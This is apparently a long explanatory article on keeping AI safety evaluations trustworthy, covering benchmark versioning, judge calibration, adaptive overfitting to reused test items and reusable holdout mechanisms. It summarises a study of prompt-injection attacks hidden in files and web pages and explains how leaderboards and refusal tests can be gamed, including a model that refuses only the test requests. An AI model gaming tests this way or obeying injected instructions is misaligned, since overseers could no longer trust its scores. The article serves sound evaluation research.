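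UK AISI publishes Inspect Evals, a library of more than 200 ready-made tests for its Inspect software. Under the library's *Task Versioning* policy, each test has a version made up of a number and a letter, such as 3-A. The maintainers raise the number when a change could alter the score of an unchanged model, such as new data, new prompts, new scoring rules or a bug fix that affects results. They advance the letter when a change affects how users call the test, for example when the setting "max_toks" is renamed "max_tokens". One update can change both.

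Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* applies the policy to MLE-bench, a benchmark in which agents enter past machine-learning competitions. On 26 February 2026 the benchmark's version changed from 3-A to 4-B. The maintainers had raised the time limit to six minutes per competition, which could improve scores, and had added settings for processing power and memory. In the worked example, which uses illustrative figures, GPT-4o submits a valid entry in 90.9% of competitions on version 3, and GPT-5 in 95.5% on version 4. Some or all of the improvement could come from the longer time limit.

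An evaluator can make the comparison fair in two ways. One is to rerun the older model on the current version, which in the example gives GPT-4o 92.0% and GPT-5 95.5%. The other is to pin the old version, meaning install it again and test the new model on it, which gives GPT-4o 90.9% and GPT-5 94.0%. The gap is about three points either way, and the individual scores have standard errors of four to seven points, so the example is not good evidence that GPT-5 is better at submitting valid entries.

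Rerunning applies the latest corrections to every model, but the work grows with the number of older models, and some may no longer be available. Pinning requires running only the new model, but it keeps any faults in the old version and may rely on outdated software. To pin MLE-bench at 3-A, Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* tells users to find the change that introduced 4-B, install the code as it stood just before that change, and check that the software reports the right version.

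The same guide reports that GPT-4o won medals at a rate of 18.2% on version 3-A and 31.8% on 4-B, and attributes the difference to the longer time limit. This explanation is plausible, but the results support it only weakly. The rates correspond to 4 and 7 medals in 22 competitions. If we treat the runs as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 13 points, roughly the size of the difference. A new version number means that scores may not be comparable, but measuring how far they have moved requires a rerun with enough items.

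Which version number people quote also matters. Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy* describes a separate number for the whole library, under which corrections to scorers and datasets count as patches, the smallest kind of release. Someone who watched only that number could mistake a correction that changes scores for routine maintenance. Terminal-Bench's *Versioning* likewise describes three-part version numbers for datasets, with each patch added to the branch named after the first two parts. A paper that cites only those two parts doesn't identify the exact data.

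Both schemes depend on maintainers recognising that a change affects scores. This can fail, as when a τ²-bench release revised 14 airline tasks without warning that scores might not be comparable with earlier ones. Hashes would have revealed the revision to anyone who checked them, so evaluators have reason to use them alongside version numbers.

### Checking the frozen instrument

Evaluators can check whether the judge's grading has changed by having it regrade the calibration set at every run. Li used this approach to detect judge drift in live products. It is especially useful with a hosted judge, because evaluators can't hash its weights.

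The set can also show what a given score means. Let s be the share of genuine refusals that the judge marks as refusals, and c the share of compliant replies that it marks as compliant. If the true refusal rate is p, the judge's rate will on average be

q = ps + (1 − p)(1 − c),

and solving for p gives

p = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

Suppose the judge correctly labels 98% of refusals and 90% of compliant replies. A measured refusal rate of 95% then implies a true rate of 96.6%. If the provider changes the judge and it now correctly labels 99% of refusals but only 70% of compliant replies, the same 95% implies a true rate of 94.2%. The model's behaviour has become worse with no change in its score, and only the calibration set reveals this.

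This correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on new replies as on the calibration set. That assumption may not hold for a new model that evades requests in an unfamiliar way. The evaluators then need to have people grade some of that model's replies too, and to keep the original set unchanged so they can still detect changes in the judge.

Evaluators should also publish how many runs the harness attempted, how many it graded and why it didn't grade the rest. Those counts would have exposed HAL's ungraded conversations. Xiao keeps timeouts, retries and provider failures in the record. In the comparison of three agent harnesses, all 2,448 attempts ran successfully, so missing runs can't explain why the scores differed.

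When the grading code changes, evaluators can regrade the saved replies and publish the difference in each model's score, along with the number of verdicts that changed in each direction. Correcting only some of the scores creates a new inconsistency. When Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's multi-agent score on the web-research benchmark, it also reported in the changelog that it had re-verified only the best-scoring single-agent configuration, so comparing that configuration with the others means comparing a checked score with unchecked ones.

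### Guidance from Anthropic and NIST

Anthropic divides its November 2026 guidance into design, running and reporting, and starts from the premise that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. The guidance covers requests for harmful material and innocent requests that carry a risk, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. Refusing a dosage question is often wrong. An evaluator who added such questions to Refusal-500 would have to replace the scoring rule as well as the items, which would make it a different test. Anthropic also acknowledges that researchers have repeatedly found AI evaluations easy to game, a problem that freezing the files doesn't solve.

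NIST, the US standards agency, has so far approached the subject through drafts and public comment. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft called AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026. The draft describes voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running tests and reporting results, which are meant to support valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations. NIST asked commenters which of the practices were already established and which were still emerging. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a later draft for comment on 24 November. That draft concerns uplift, or how much a system improves what its users can do.

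*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on AI 800-2 with more specific advice. Grading should always be comparable, with the same criteria and graders for every model. How strictly to standardise prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the test. An evaluator measuring the most a model can do may have to adapt the prompt to that model, because a poor result from a badly suited prompt is weak evidence of what the model can do. Evaluators who make such changes should document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results.

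This is a good reason not to freeze every test in the same way. A refusal test that tracks a product over time needs fixed prompts. A test of whether a model can help build a weapon could underestimate a new model if the evaluators keep prompts they tuned for an old one. They could instead fix the procedure for finding a good prompt, including how many attempts and how much computing power each model gets. The document mainly covers capability tests and excludes refusal tests, but its reasons for keeping graders fixed apply equally to both.

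It also recommends checking automated grading against human judgements on a representative sample. For refusal tests, evaluators should add extra compliant replies to that sample. If a model refuses 95% of requests, a random sample of 200 replies will contain only about ten compliant ones, too few to tell whether the automated judge catches 90% of them or 70%. Evaluators should also calculate the judge's two error rates separately.

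### Retired judges

Providers withdraw old models, and a harness that depends on a withdrawn judge can't run again. No hash can bring the judge back.

Evaluators can avoid the problem by using an open-weight judge, whose files they can store and hash. It may grade less accurately than the best hosted model, but evaluators can measure the difference on the calibration set. A weaker judge with known, stable errors is often better for tracking changes over time, though it is a poor choice for deciding a borderline case.

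If evaluators choose a hosted judge, they need to prepare for its withdrawal. While the old judge and its successor are both available, the evaluators can have each grade the calibration set and all saved replies. The developer in the refusal example could use the successor to regrade every earlier release whose replies it had kept. The successor's grades then belong to a new version of the test with its own history. The developer still can't find out how the old judge would have graded next year's model, because the comparison only measures how the judges differ on existing replies, and a future model may produce more ambiguous ones.

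### Faults that a freeze preserves

A frozen harness keeps its bugs, including grading faults like HAL's and faults in the software underneath the test. UK AISI recently fixed a function in Inspect that left out some samples when reading logs, and also stopped agents' commands from bypassing the transcript and the checks on output. An evaluator who pins an earlier version keeps both faults, and the second could hide the behaviour that a safety test is meant to detect.

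This objection is strong against basing decisions on an old version just because it is frozen, but much weaker against freezing itself, which allows any correction that is made as a new version. Once evaluators know of a serious fault, they should base decisions on the corrected harness and keep the old one to measure how much the correction changed the results. Regrading saved replies after a grading fault usually costs little, whereas rerunning agents can be expensive.

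People look harder for faults when they dislike a score. If a judge marks 475 of 500 replies as refusals and makes ten mistakes in each direction, the mistakes cancel out and the true refusal rate is 95%. A developer who reviews only the 25 recorded failures will find ten that were really refusals and raise the score to 97%, which is too high even though each correction is right. To avoid this, the developer has to review passes as well as failures and apply the same corrections to every model. Version numbers don't prevent one-sided corrections, but outsiders can notice them if the developer also publishes the changes made in each direction.

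### Environments that keep changing

Some tests depend on things that evaluators don't control. Version 3-A of MLE-bench exists because the maintainers had to skip one competition that was unavailable. Agents that browse the web or use online services work in an environment that may change daily.

Evaluators can often replace the live environment with a copy. In *HarnessRisk*, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 128 tasks in which an attacker had hidden an instruction in a file, message or web page. Before every run, they restored the same files, stored memory and mock services, and they cut off the outside network, so that leftovers from earlier runs and changes on the web would not affect their comparison of agent harnesses. Attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded 54.7% of the time in one harness, OpenClaw, and 12.6% in another, Nanobot. MiniMax M3 was safer than GLM-5.2 in OpenClaw,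 where 31.2% of attacks on it succeeded, but less safe in Nanobot, where 26.8% did.

Replacing live services with mock ones or closed copies makes a test less realistic. A mock payment service responds only in the ways its designers thought of, and an agent that behaves safely with it may encounter different responses from a real one. For some tests, such as those of web research, a closed copy would remove much of what the evaluators want to measure. They can still freeze the prompts, grader and settings, and run the old and new models during the same days. Changes on the web will then affect both models, so the difference between their scores remains informative, even though neither score is comparable with one from the year before.

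## Why repeated testing on the same items misleads

A frozen harness can match its manifest exactly and still produce inflated scores. A developer who tunes the model in the refusal example gets feedback from the same 500 requests every time. If that sample happens to contain many phishing requests and few about poisons, a change that mainly improves refusals of phishing requests will look better than it is, however often the developer repeats the test.

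We can write the score of a model f on a sample S as

score(f) = rate(f) + error(f, S),

where rate(f) is the share of all such requests that the model refuses, and error(f, S) is due to the particular items in the sample. A developer who keeps every change that raises the score will keep some that only raised the error. With new items for each test, the error would differ each time and these gains would not build up. With frozen items they do, and this is adaptive overfitting.

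Adaptive data analysis is the field that studies this problem. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues started it with *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015). They asked how many questions a researcher can answer correctly from one sample if each question may depend on earlier answers.

### Models chosen before any scores are known

Suppose first that a developer picks k models before seeing any results, and that the n test items are independent random draws from the population of requests. For a single model, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the score misses the true rate by more than ε to at most 2exp(−2ε²n). The probability that this happens to at least one of the k models can't exceed the sum of the individual probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. As Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, write it, the probability of any such miss is at most

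2k exp(−2ε²n).

Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / 2n).

With 500 items and δ = 0.05, the error bound is 6.1 percentage points for one model, 8.2 for twenty and 10.3 for a thousand. These margins are wider than the two points or so that the standard error gave for a 95% refusal rate, because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any refusal rate. But they grow very slowly with the number of models, and going from twenty to a thousand adds only about two points.

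Now suppose the developer chooses each model after seeing the earlier scores. Blum and Hardt write this as

f_t = A(f₁, R₁, …, f_{t−1}, R_{t−1}),

where R₁ is the score reported for the first model, and A is whatever procedure the developer follows to get from past results to the next model. The union bound still works, since probabilities add in this way however the models are related. Hoeffding's inequality is what fails. It applies to a model chosen without reference to the sample, and f_t depends on the sample through the earlier scores.

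Suppose a developer adds a line to the system prompt, tests it on a sample of 500 requests, and keeps it if the refusal score rises. Suppose also that the line has no effect on the true refusal rate. Averaged over all the samples the developer could have drawn, the score with the line is correct. But the developer keeps the line only if the score happens to rise, and averaged over the samples where that happens, the score is too high. Every later model that includes the line starts with this excess.

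### Freedman's paradox

Statisticians have long been able to correct for running many tests and reporting the best one, as long as the analyst can list the tests beforehand. In 1983, the statistician David Freedman published a simulation that illustrates what happens when they can't be listed.

Suppose an analyst has 100 variables that might explain some outcome, but none of them is related to it. At the usual 5% significance level, about five will look significant by chance. Reporting those five as discoveries would be an ordinary multiple-testing error, which the analyst could avoid by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05%. In Freedman's procedure, the analyst instead drops the variables that look insignificant and fits the equation again with the rest. *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, describes how the second fit then finds significant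 relationships where none exist.

Correcting the second fit for five tests would not be enough, because the data determined which five variables it included. A full correction would have to cover every set of variables the first step could have selected, and 100 variables have 2¹⁰⁰ subsets. Dwork and colleagues describe this as an implicit and potentially very large multiple-comparisons problem, and borrow Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken's name for it, the "garden of forking paths".

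*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction for AI agents that improve themselves by testing modifications on a fixed benchmark. Picking the best of several candidates tends to overstate the winner's quality, and testing for many rounds makes at least one error likely. Both problems would occur even with new items in every round, and standard corrections can handle them. Reusing the items adds a further error because later candidates then depend on the data used to judge them.

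### Scoring 71% with no skill

To see how large this error can get, suppose a test has n yes/no items whose answers are secret. Someone who knows nothing about the subject submits k sheets of random answers and learns the score of each. They flip every answer on the sheets that scored below half, so that those sheets score above half, and then combine all the sheets by majority vote on each item. Blum and Hardt describe a version that discards the low-scoring sheets. Flipping them instead uses every sheet and simplifies the arithmetic.

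Count each answer as +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. On a random sheet the total is as likely to be positive as negative, and for large n its average size, ignoring the sign, is about √(2n/π). Flipping makes every total positive. The average value of an answer on a flipped sheet is therefore

√(2n/π) / n = √(2/(πn)).

For 1,000 items this is 0.025, so a typical sheet now has 51.3% of its answers right instead of 50%.

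The vote turns these small advantages into a large one. On any single item, the k votes add up to k√(2/(πn)) on average, with a standard deviation of about √k. The majority is right when the sum is positive, which happens with probability

Φ(k√(2/(πn)) / √k) = Φ(√(2k/(πn))),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With n = 1,000 and k = 500, this is Φ(0.564), or about 71%.

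The best single sheet out of 500 would typically score about 55%. If someone had fixed 501 random sheets in advance, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound would put all their scores within 7 points of 50% with 95% probability. The combined sheet scored 21 points above 50% because its author had seen the other sheets' scores before writing it. Nothing in it would help with new items. Blum and Hardt simulated this with 12,000 items, of which only 4,000 counted towards the reported score. The combined answers scored well on those 4,000 but did no better than chance on the other 8,000.

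For small x, Φ(x) is close to ½ + x/√(2π), so the score is roughly

½ + (1/π)√(k/n).

The gain grows with the square root of k/n, so quadrupling the number of submissions roughly doubles it. On 1,000 items, 50 submissions give about 57% and 200 give about 64%. Dwork and colleagues find the same growth in a different setting. Their analyst checks whether each of d unrelated attributes has a positive or negative average in the sample, then combines them all in one linear model, where each attribute's weight has the same sign as its average. Although the model has no true strength, its apparent strength is √(2d/(πn)).

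Because of the square root, solving the problem with a larger test takes a very large number of items. About 12,400 items are enough to keep the errors of 500 models chosen in advance below 2 points, and about 15,300 are enough for 5,000 models. But keeping the majority-vote gain below 2 points takes about 127,000 items for 500 submissions and about 1.27 million for 5,000.

Reporting scores less precisely doesn't help much either. Blum and Hardt prove that their attack still works if reported scores are off by as much as 1/√n, or about 3 percentage points for 1,000 items, so rounding to a whole percentage would not stop it. The version with flipping only requires knowing whether each answer sheet scored above or below half.

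### Counting what the feedback can reveal

Each of those above-or-below answers conveys one bit of information, and the number of bits puts an upper bound on how much damage the feedback can do. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) makes this argument for feedback of any kind.

Suppose a developer gets b pass/fail answers from a test. There are at most 2^b possible sequences of answers. If the developer's choices depend on the test items only through these answers, each sequence leads to one particular next model. In principle, someone could write down all 2^b of these models before anyone drew the test items. Every model on the list is then fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality applies to each, and the union bound covers them all. The developer's actual model is somewhere on the list, so with probability 1 − δ its score is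 off by at most

ε = √((b ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2n).

The same reasoning works for other kinds of feedback, with the number of possible histories in place of 2^b. For 500 items and δ = 0.05, the bounds are:

| Feedback from earlier tests | Possible histories | Error bound for the next model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 6 points |
| 20 pass/fail answers, stopping at the third pass | At most 1,351 | 10 points |
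| 20 pass/fail answers | About 1 million | 13 points |
| 20 exact scores | About 10⁵⁴ | 36 points |
| One list of which items the model failed | 2⁵⁰⁰ | 59 points |

The second row uses an idea from Sun and colleagues, who count histories by the number of times a candidate passes. If passes are rare, most of the 2²⁰ sequences can't occur. This is valid only if the developer commits to the stopping rule beforehand. Thresholdout and the Ladder, two mechanisms for reusing a test set, also work by limiting what the answers reveal.

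The last row gives evaluators a reason to be more careful with item-level results than with scores. A developer who saw the list of failures just once could add a rule for each failed request, and the next score would be close to 100% regardless of how the model handled other requests.

These figures are upper limits. A developer who isn't trying to exploit the test may stay far below them, but one who is can get fairly close. For 500 bits and 1,000 items, the formula gives a limit of 42 points, and a developer with no knowledge of the subject can gain half of that using the majority vote.

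Ordinary development often does less harm, perhaps partly because its results are simple. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026), an AI agent used a validation set to search for good machine-learning models, and the researchers tested whether a second agent could match its performance from the training data and an extremely short prompt. The results support the idea that successful strategies are simple enough to describe this way. When the researchers deliberately made the first agent overfit, short prompts no longer reproduced its results. If b bits are enough to describe a strategy, it is one of at most 2^b strategies, however many times the agent queried the validation set, so the bound on overfitting depends on the length of the description instead of the amount of feedback.

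### Limits on any method of answering

A harness that simply reports scores is open to the majority-vote attack. Computer scientists have shown that there are limits to how many questions even a cleverer way of answering can handle safely. They study statistical queries, which ask what share of a population has some property, such as what share of harmful requests a model refuses.

If questions are chosen in advance, n samples are enough to accurately answer a number of them that is almost exponential in n. The limit is much lower for adaptive questions, which can depend on earlier answers. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that no computationally efficient method can accurately answer slightly more than n³ adaptive questions for every possible population and every possible analyst. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive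 Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered this limit to the order of n². It can't be lowered much further, because Dwork and colleagues had already found an efficient method that can handle about n² questions by adding random noise to its answers.

Both proofs use an analyst who works out which items are in the sample. The analyst builds questions from fingerprinting codes, which were invented to trace pirated films and software back to the buyers who leaked them. Accurate answers reveal the items in a similar way. Once the analyst knows nearly all the items, they can easily ask a question on which the sample is unrepresentative. The equivalent for a refusal test would be a model that scores 100% by refusing the 500 test requests but complies with everything else, so that its true refusal rate is near zero.

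The theorems rest on several assumptions:

- One-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. The proofs use encryption to keep the answering method from learning anything about the population from the questions themselves.
- The data have enough dimensions. If each item consists of d yes/no attributes, 2^d must grow faster than any power of n. Otherwise a moderately large sample would cover the whole population. Written requests easily have enough possible variety, though proving the result for the smallest d that meets this condition requires one-way functions that take exponential time to reverse.
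- The analyst knows the population and may even have designed it.

Some of these conditions can be relaxed. Hardt and Ullman's proof needs no cryptography for methods, such as an ordinary test harness, whose answers depend only on how the question applies to the sampled items. Steinke and Ullman prove a version that holds even with unlimited computing power, if d is on the order of n².

The least realistic assumption is that the analyst knows the population, since someone who knew the true refusal rate would not need to run a test. *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model* (Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia, 2023) therefore separates the party that creates the population from the analyst who asks the questions, and does not let them communicate. It shows that every efficient method still fails after about n² questions, although the proof requires public-key cryptography, a stronger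 assumption than one-way functions.

The outlook is more hopeful if a method doesn't have to work for every population. *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* (Huh, 2026) gives an efficient method whose sample size grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions. It works if the population is "dense" relative to one that everybody can already sample from. For example, the condition holds if filtering the known population produces the one being studied and keeps at least a share λ of the original. Harmful requests might meet this condition as a subset of a provider's overall traffic. But the required sample grows with 1/(λε⁴), where ε is the permitted error. If 1% of requests are harmful and ε is 0.05, that factor alone is 16 million, which makes the method impractical for a refusal test.

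For 500 items, n² is 250,000, but evaluators should not treat this as a safe number of tests. The theorems describe how the limit grows and leave out constant factors, and a harness that reports plain scores can give misleading results after far fewer tests, as the majority vote shows.

### Choosing among checkpoints

How much of this applies to a safety team depends on how the team works. Suppose it saves twenty checkpoints (copies of a model at different stages of training), tests each on the 500 requests and releases the one with the highest refusal score. Nobody used the scores to guide the training, so the checkpoints can be treated as fixed in advance. This is ordinary multiple testing, with an error bound of 8 points.

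The winner's score will still tend to be too high. If every checkpoint has a true refusal rate of 93% and their errors are independent, the best of the twenty will score about 95.1% on average, enough to pass a 94% threshold that all of them should fail. In practice, checkpoints from the same training run tend to fail on the same requests, which reduces the effect. With a correlation of 0.75 between their scores, the winner would average 94.1%. Running the winner again on the same requests would remove only the luck that came from random wording. To measure its refusal rate fairly, the team needs requests that it did not use to choose the winner.

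Choosing the top scorer is still reasonable, because when the checkpoints really differ, a better one is more likely to score higher. The inflated score is a problem mainly when the team reports it or compares it with a threshold.

If the team instead looks at the scores, adjusts the training data and trains another model, the checkpoints are no longer fixed in advance. After twenty rounds, the bound is 13 points if the team sees only passes and failures, and 36 points if it sees exact scores. Reading the replies that the judge marked as failures is often the best way to find out what is wrong with a model, but it makes the bound useless in practice.

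The argument from counting feedback also depends on assumptions, two of which Sun and colleagues state for their method. The test items must be independent of the initial system and everything else that shaped the search from the start, and they may influence later candidates only through the recorded decisions. A safety team can easily violate the first assumption without noticing. If it used the same 500 requests to select last year's release and now trains this year's model from that release, the new model already depends on the items, so the count of past feedback has to include last year's tests. The items must also be random draws from the population, which hand-written requests are not.

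The worst-case results, however, assume someone who is trying to defeat the test, and a safety team normally isn't. Most changes to training affect whole categories of requests, so the team can't adjust individual answers the way the majority-vote attack does. The team also already knows the correct answers, since the model should refuse every request on the list. Even a model that learns to refuse everything doesn't get an inflated score, because its true refusal rate is 100%.

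A team can nevertheless reproduce the attack by accident. Suppose it starts with a model that refuses 455 of the 500 requests, or 91%, and tries twenty small changes to a safety filter, one at a time. None has a real effect on the refusal rate, but each flips the outcome of four test requests, and each flip is equally likely to add or remove a refusal. The team keeps the filter changes that raise the score. The four flips move the score up or down by an average of 1.5 requests, so keeping only the gains adds an average of 0.75 refusals per change tried. If the effects add up, the twenty trials add 15 refusals and raise the score to 470 out of 500, or 94%, while the refusal rate for other harmful requests stays at 91%.

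Automated research makes this kind of search much easier. In an experiment by Sun and colleagues, a language model proposed up to eight modifications to a classification program in each of 200 rounds, all tested on the same items. When the system adopted each round's best-scoring modification if it showed any gain, 75 of about 390 adoptions over thirty runs brought no real improvement, as measured on separate data. Those runs used 2,000 test items. With 10,000, the count was still 71 of about 430.

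Overall, reusing the items had a small effect. With 2,000 items, the final programs were on average 7.0 points more accurate than the initial one, and the reused items overstated this gain by only 0.4 points. The experiment also can't show how many of the mistaken adoptions were due to adaptive choice. A standard correction for 1,600 comparisons, which ignores adaptivity, prevented all of them. With 2,000 items, however, the correction was so strict that the programs improved by only 2.4 points.

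## Mechanisms that let a test set be reused

A reusable holdout limits what each answer reveals about a holdout set, so developers can query the set many times. The evaluator must keep the items private and answer developers' questions according to fixed rules. Some rules allow slightly imprecise scores, while others allow only yes or no.

### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout for a developer with two sets of items: a training set to use freely, and a holdout set that only the mechanism can read. For a refusal test, the training set could be 500 harmful requests that the team works with every day, and the holdout set another 500 from the same source. A query is anything between 0 and 1 that we can average over items, such as whether a particular model refuses. The evaluator chooses a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B, and the mechanism then follows these steps:

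1. Add random noise to T.
2. For each query, compute the average on the training set and the average on the holdout set.
3. Add fresh noise to the threshold and compare it with the gap between the two averages. If the gap is smaller, return the training average.
4. If the gap is larger, return the holdout average plus noise, reduce B by one, and draw new noise for T.
5. When B reaches zero, stop answering.

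The noise comes from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and tails that shrink exponentially. Its scale is 2σ in the first step, 4σ in the third and σ in the fourth.

Suppose T is 3 percentage points. If a model refuses 95% of the training requests and 94% of the holdout requests, the mechanism will usually return 95%. The developer already knew that number, and learns only that the holdout score is close to it. If the next model refuses 97% of the training requests but 90% of the holdout requests, the mechanism might return 90.4%, and the budget falls by one. The mechanism therefore generally reveals a holdout score only when it differs from the training score by more than about T.

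This saves budget only if the developer's estimates are usually right. A team that trains its models on the 500 training requests may see refusal rates near 100% on them every time, and would exhaust the budget within a few queries if it submitted those rates as its estimates. Dwork and colleagues point out that the first estimate doesn't have to come from a training set, so the team could submit a more cautious forecast. They also describe a one-sided version that reacts only when the developer's estimate is too favourable, which suits a safety test.

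### Why noise prevents overfitting

Thresholdout relies on differential privacy, which computer scientists developed to protect individuals whose records are in a database. An algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets S and S′ that differ in one item and any set O of possible outputs,

P(A(S) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · P(A(S′) ∈ O) + δ.

If ε and δ are small, replacing one item hardly changes the probability of any output. Suppose a developer uses such outputs to choose a query φ, and take δ = 0 for simplicity. Let x be one of the holdout items and x′ a new item from the same population. If we swap them, the probability that the developer chooses any particular φ changes by a factor of at most e^ε. After the swap, x is the new item and x′ is in the holdout set. On average, therefore,

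E[φ(x)] ≤ e^ε · E[φ(x′)].

The left side is the expected holdout score, and the right side is e^ε times the expected true rate. With ε = 0.01, the holdout score can exceed the true rate on average by only about 1% of that rate, however the developer chooses φ. A model that did well only on the holdout items would violate this inequality. Dwork and colleagues prove a stronger result that limits the probability of a large error as well as the average error.

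Two other properties make this useful for a long series of tests. Anything a developer computes from private answers is just as private, so analyzing them cannot undo the protection. The ε values of successive answers add up, even when each question depends on earlier answers.

Replacing one of n items changes an average by at most 1/n, so Laplace noise of scale σ makes a released average private with ε = 1/(σn). Over a full run of Thresholdout, ε is at most 2B/(σn). Half of this comes from the B released values and half from the comparisons that triggered them. Comparisons that stay below the threshold add nothing to ε, so the mechanism can answer far more than B queries.

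### Fourteen million items

Theorem 25 in Dwork and colleagues' paper turns this into a guarantee. Choose a tolerance τ, a failure probability β, a number of queries m and a budget B, and set T = 3τ/4 and σ = τ/(96 ln(4m/β)). With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the true value, as long as fewer than B of the queries so far had a training average more than τ/2 from the truth. The theorem gives two sufficient sizes for the holdout set. For small budgets, the lower one is

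n = 1536 · B · ln(4m/β) / τ².

The number of queries appears only inside a logarithm, so a very large holdout set can support an enormous number of them. The large constant in front is a problem for small sets. For 100 queries, a budget of 10, a tolerance of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, the formula gives 1536 × 10 × 8.99 / 0.01, or about 13.8 million items. Evaluating 100 models chosen in advance to the same accuracy requires 415 items.

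Safety tests often have a few hundred items. With 500, the theorem guarantees nothing even for one query and a budget of one, because the tolerance would exceed 100 percentage points. The tolerance is this large because a small test needs a lot of noise. Keeping ε at 0.1 with 500 items and a budget of 10 would require a σ of 0.4, which would blur each released refusal rate by around 40 points.

Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their experiment. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label of +1 or −1, and split them evenly into a training set and a holdout set. No method can predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. Their simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, chose the 500 with the strongest training correlations, and combined them in a simple vote. With an ordinary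 holdout set, the resulting classifier appeared to be more than 63% accurate on both sets. When the analyst could consult the holdout set only through Thresholdout, this overfitting disappeared, and the reported accuracy was close to the true 50%.

In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes carried a weak signal. Someone who knew which 20 could reach about 61% accuracy. The analyst using Thresholdout still found a good classifier despite the noise it adds.

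These runs used a threshold of 4 points and a noise setting of 1 point, with Gaussian instead of Laplace noise. At that threshold and with 10,000 queries, the theorem would require more than 7 million holdout examples even for a budget of one, but the experiment had only 10,000 holdout examples. The result is encouraging for Thresholdout's use in practice, but the experiment tested one fixed strategy that was not designed to defeat the mechanism. An evaluator who copies these looser settings has no proof that Thresholdout would withstand a different strategy.

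### SparseValidate

Much of the 14 million comes from loose constants in the proof. This is clear from SparseValidate, a simpler mechanism in the same paper that adds no noise. The developer asks yes/no questions about the holdout set, such as "Is this model's refusal rate more than 5 points below my estimate?" The evaluator stops after m questions or B "yes" answers, whichever comes first.

The guarantee comes from counting possible feedback histories, as with the pass/fail answers earlier. If at most B of m questions get a "yes", there are at most about m^B histories. For 100 questions and 10 "yes" answers, about 1,950 items are enough to keep every holdout average within 10 percentage points of the truth with 95% probability. The required size grows roughly with B ln(m)/τ², as for Thresholdout, but the constant is about one half instead of 1,536.

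SparseValidate doesn't tell the developer the right score after a "yes". Dwork and colleagues note that the same argument covers answers that include a rounded value. Rounding to the nearest 10 points would raise the requirement to about 3,100 items, still a tiny fraction of Thresholdout's. Thresholdout has the better guarantee for very large budgets, because the second size in its theorem grows with the square root of B, but in this example that size is the lower one only for budgets above roughly 30,000.

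### The Ladder

A public leaderboard only needs to show how good the best model so far is. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder mechanism for this purpose. It scores each new model on the hidden items. If the score exceeds the current best by more than a fixed step η, the mechanism publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it publishes the old best again.

With 500 harmful requests and a step of 2 points, four successive models might refuse 90.0%, 91.4%, 92.4% and 93.6%. The Ladder would publish 90%, 90%, 92% and 92%. A developer who keeps small changes because they add one or two refusals would get no signal from the published scores.

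A score between 0 and 1 can rise by η only about 1/η times, however many models people submit, so the number of possible histories stays small. Blum and Hardt prove that after t submissions the published score differs from the true rate of the best model by more than ε + η with probability at most

exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) log(4t/η) + 1).

With the best choice of η, the Ladder's error after k submissions is on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). It grows only logarithmically with k, whereas the majority-vote attack can push an ordinary leaderboard's error to the order of √(k/n). No mechanism can do better than √(log(k)/n), even if every model is fixed in advance. The theorems that limit adaptive queries to about n² don't apply, because the Ladder doesn't guarantee an accurate score for every model.

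The guarantee is still weak for small tests. With 500 items and 100 submissions, the error bound is about 42 points even with the best step size. Reducing the bound to 10 points takes about 34,000 items.

Blum and Hardt's experiments used a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size. It publishes a new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the item-by-item difference between the new model and the previous best. They call this test heuristic because it ignores both the adaptive choice of models and the number of comparisons. It still withstood the majority-vote attack on 4,000 hidden labels, even after they adapted the attack to use only submissions that had set records. Scores were inflated no more than the luckiest of k random submissions would be. Each record makes the next one harder to set, so k random submissions give the attacker only about log k records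 to combine.

They also replayed 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a photo-rating competition on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests. The Ladder produced almost the same rankings as Kaggle's ordinary leaderboard. A few of the top ten entries moved by one or two places, but the differences were not statistically significant. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the replay mainly shows that the Ladder does little harm when nobody is exploiting the leaderboard.

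The Ladder hides deterioration, which is a serious drawback for safety testing. If the fifth model refuses only 80% of the requests, the leaderboard still shows 92%. The developer learns that the model isn't a clear improvement, but can't tell a slight decline from a dangerous one. An evaluator could use the Ladder to track progress during development, but would need a separate test before a release.

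### Safety reports with many categories

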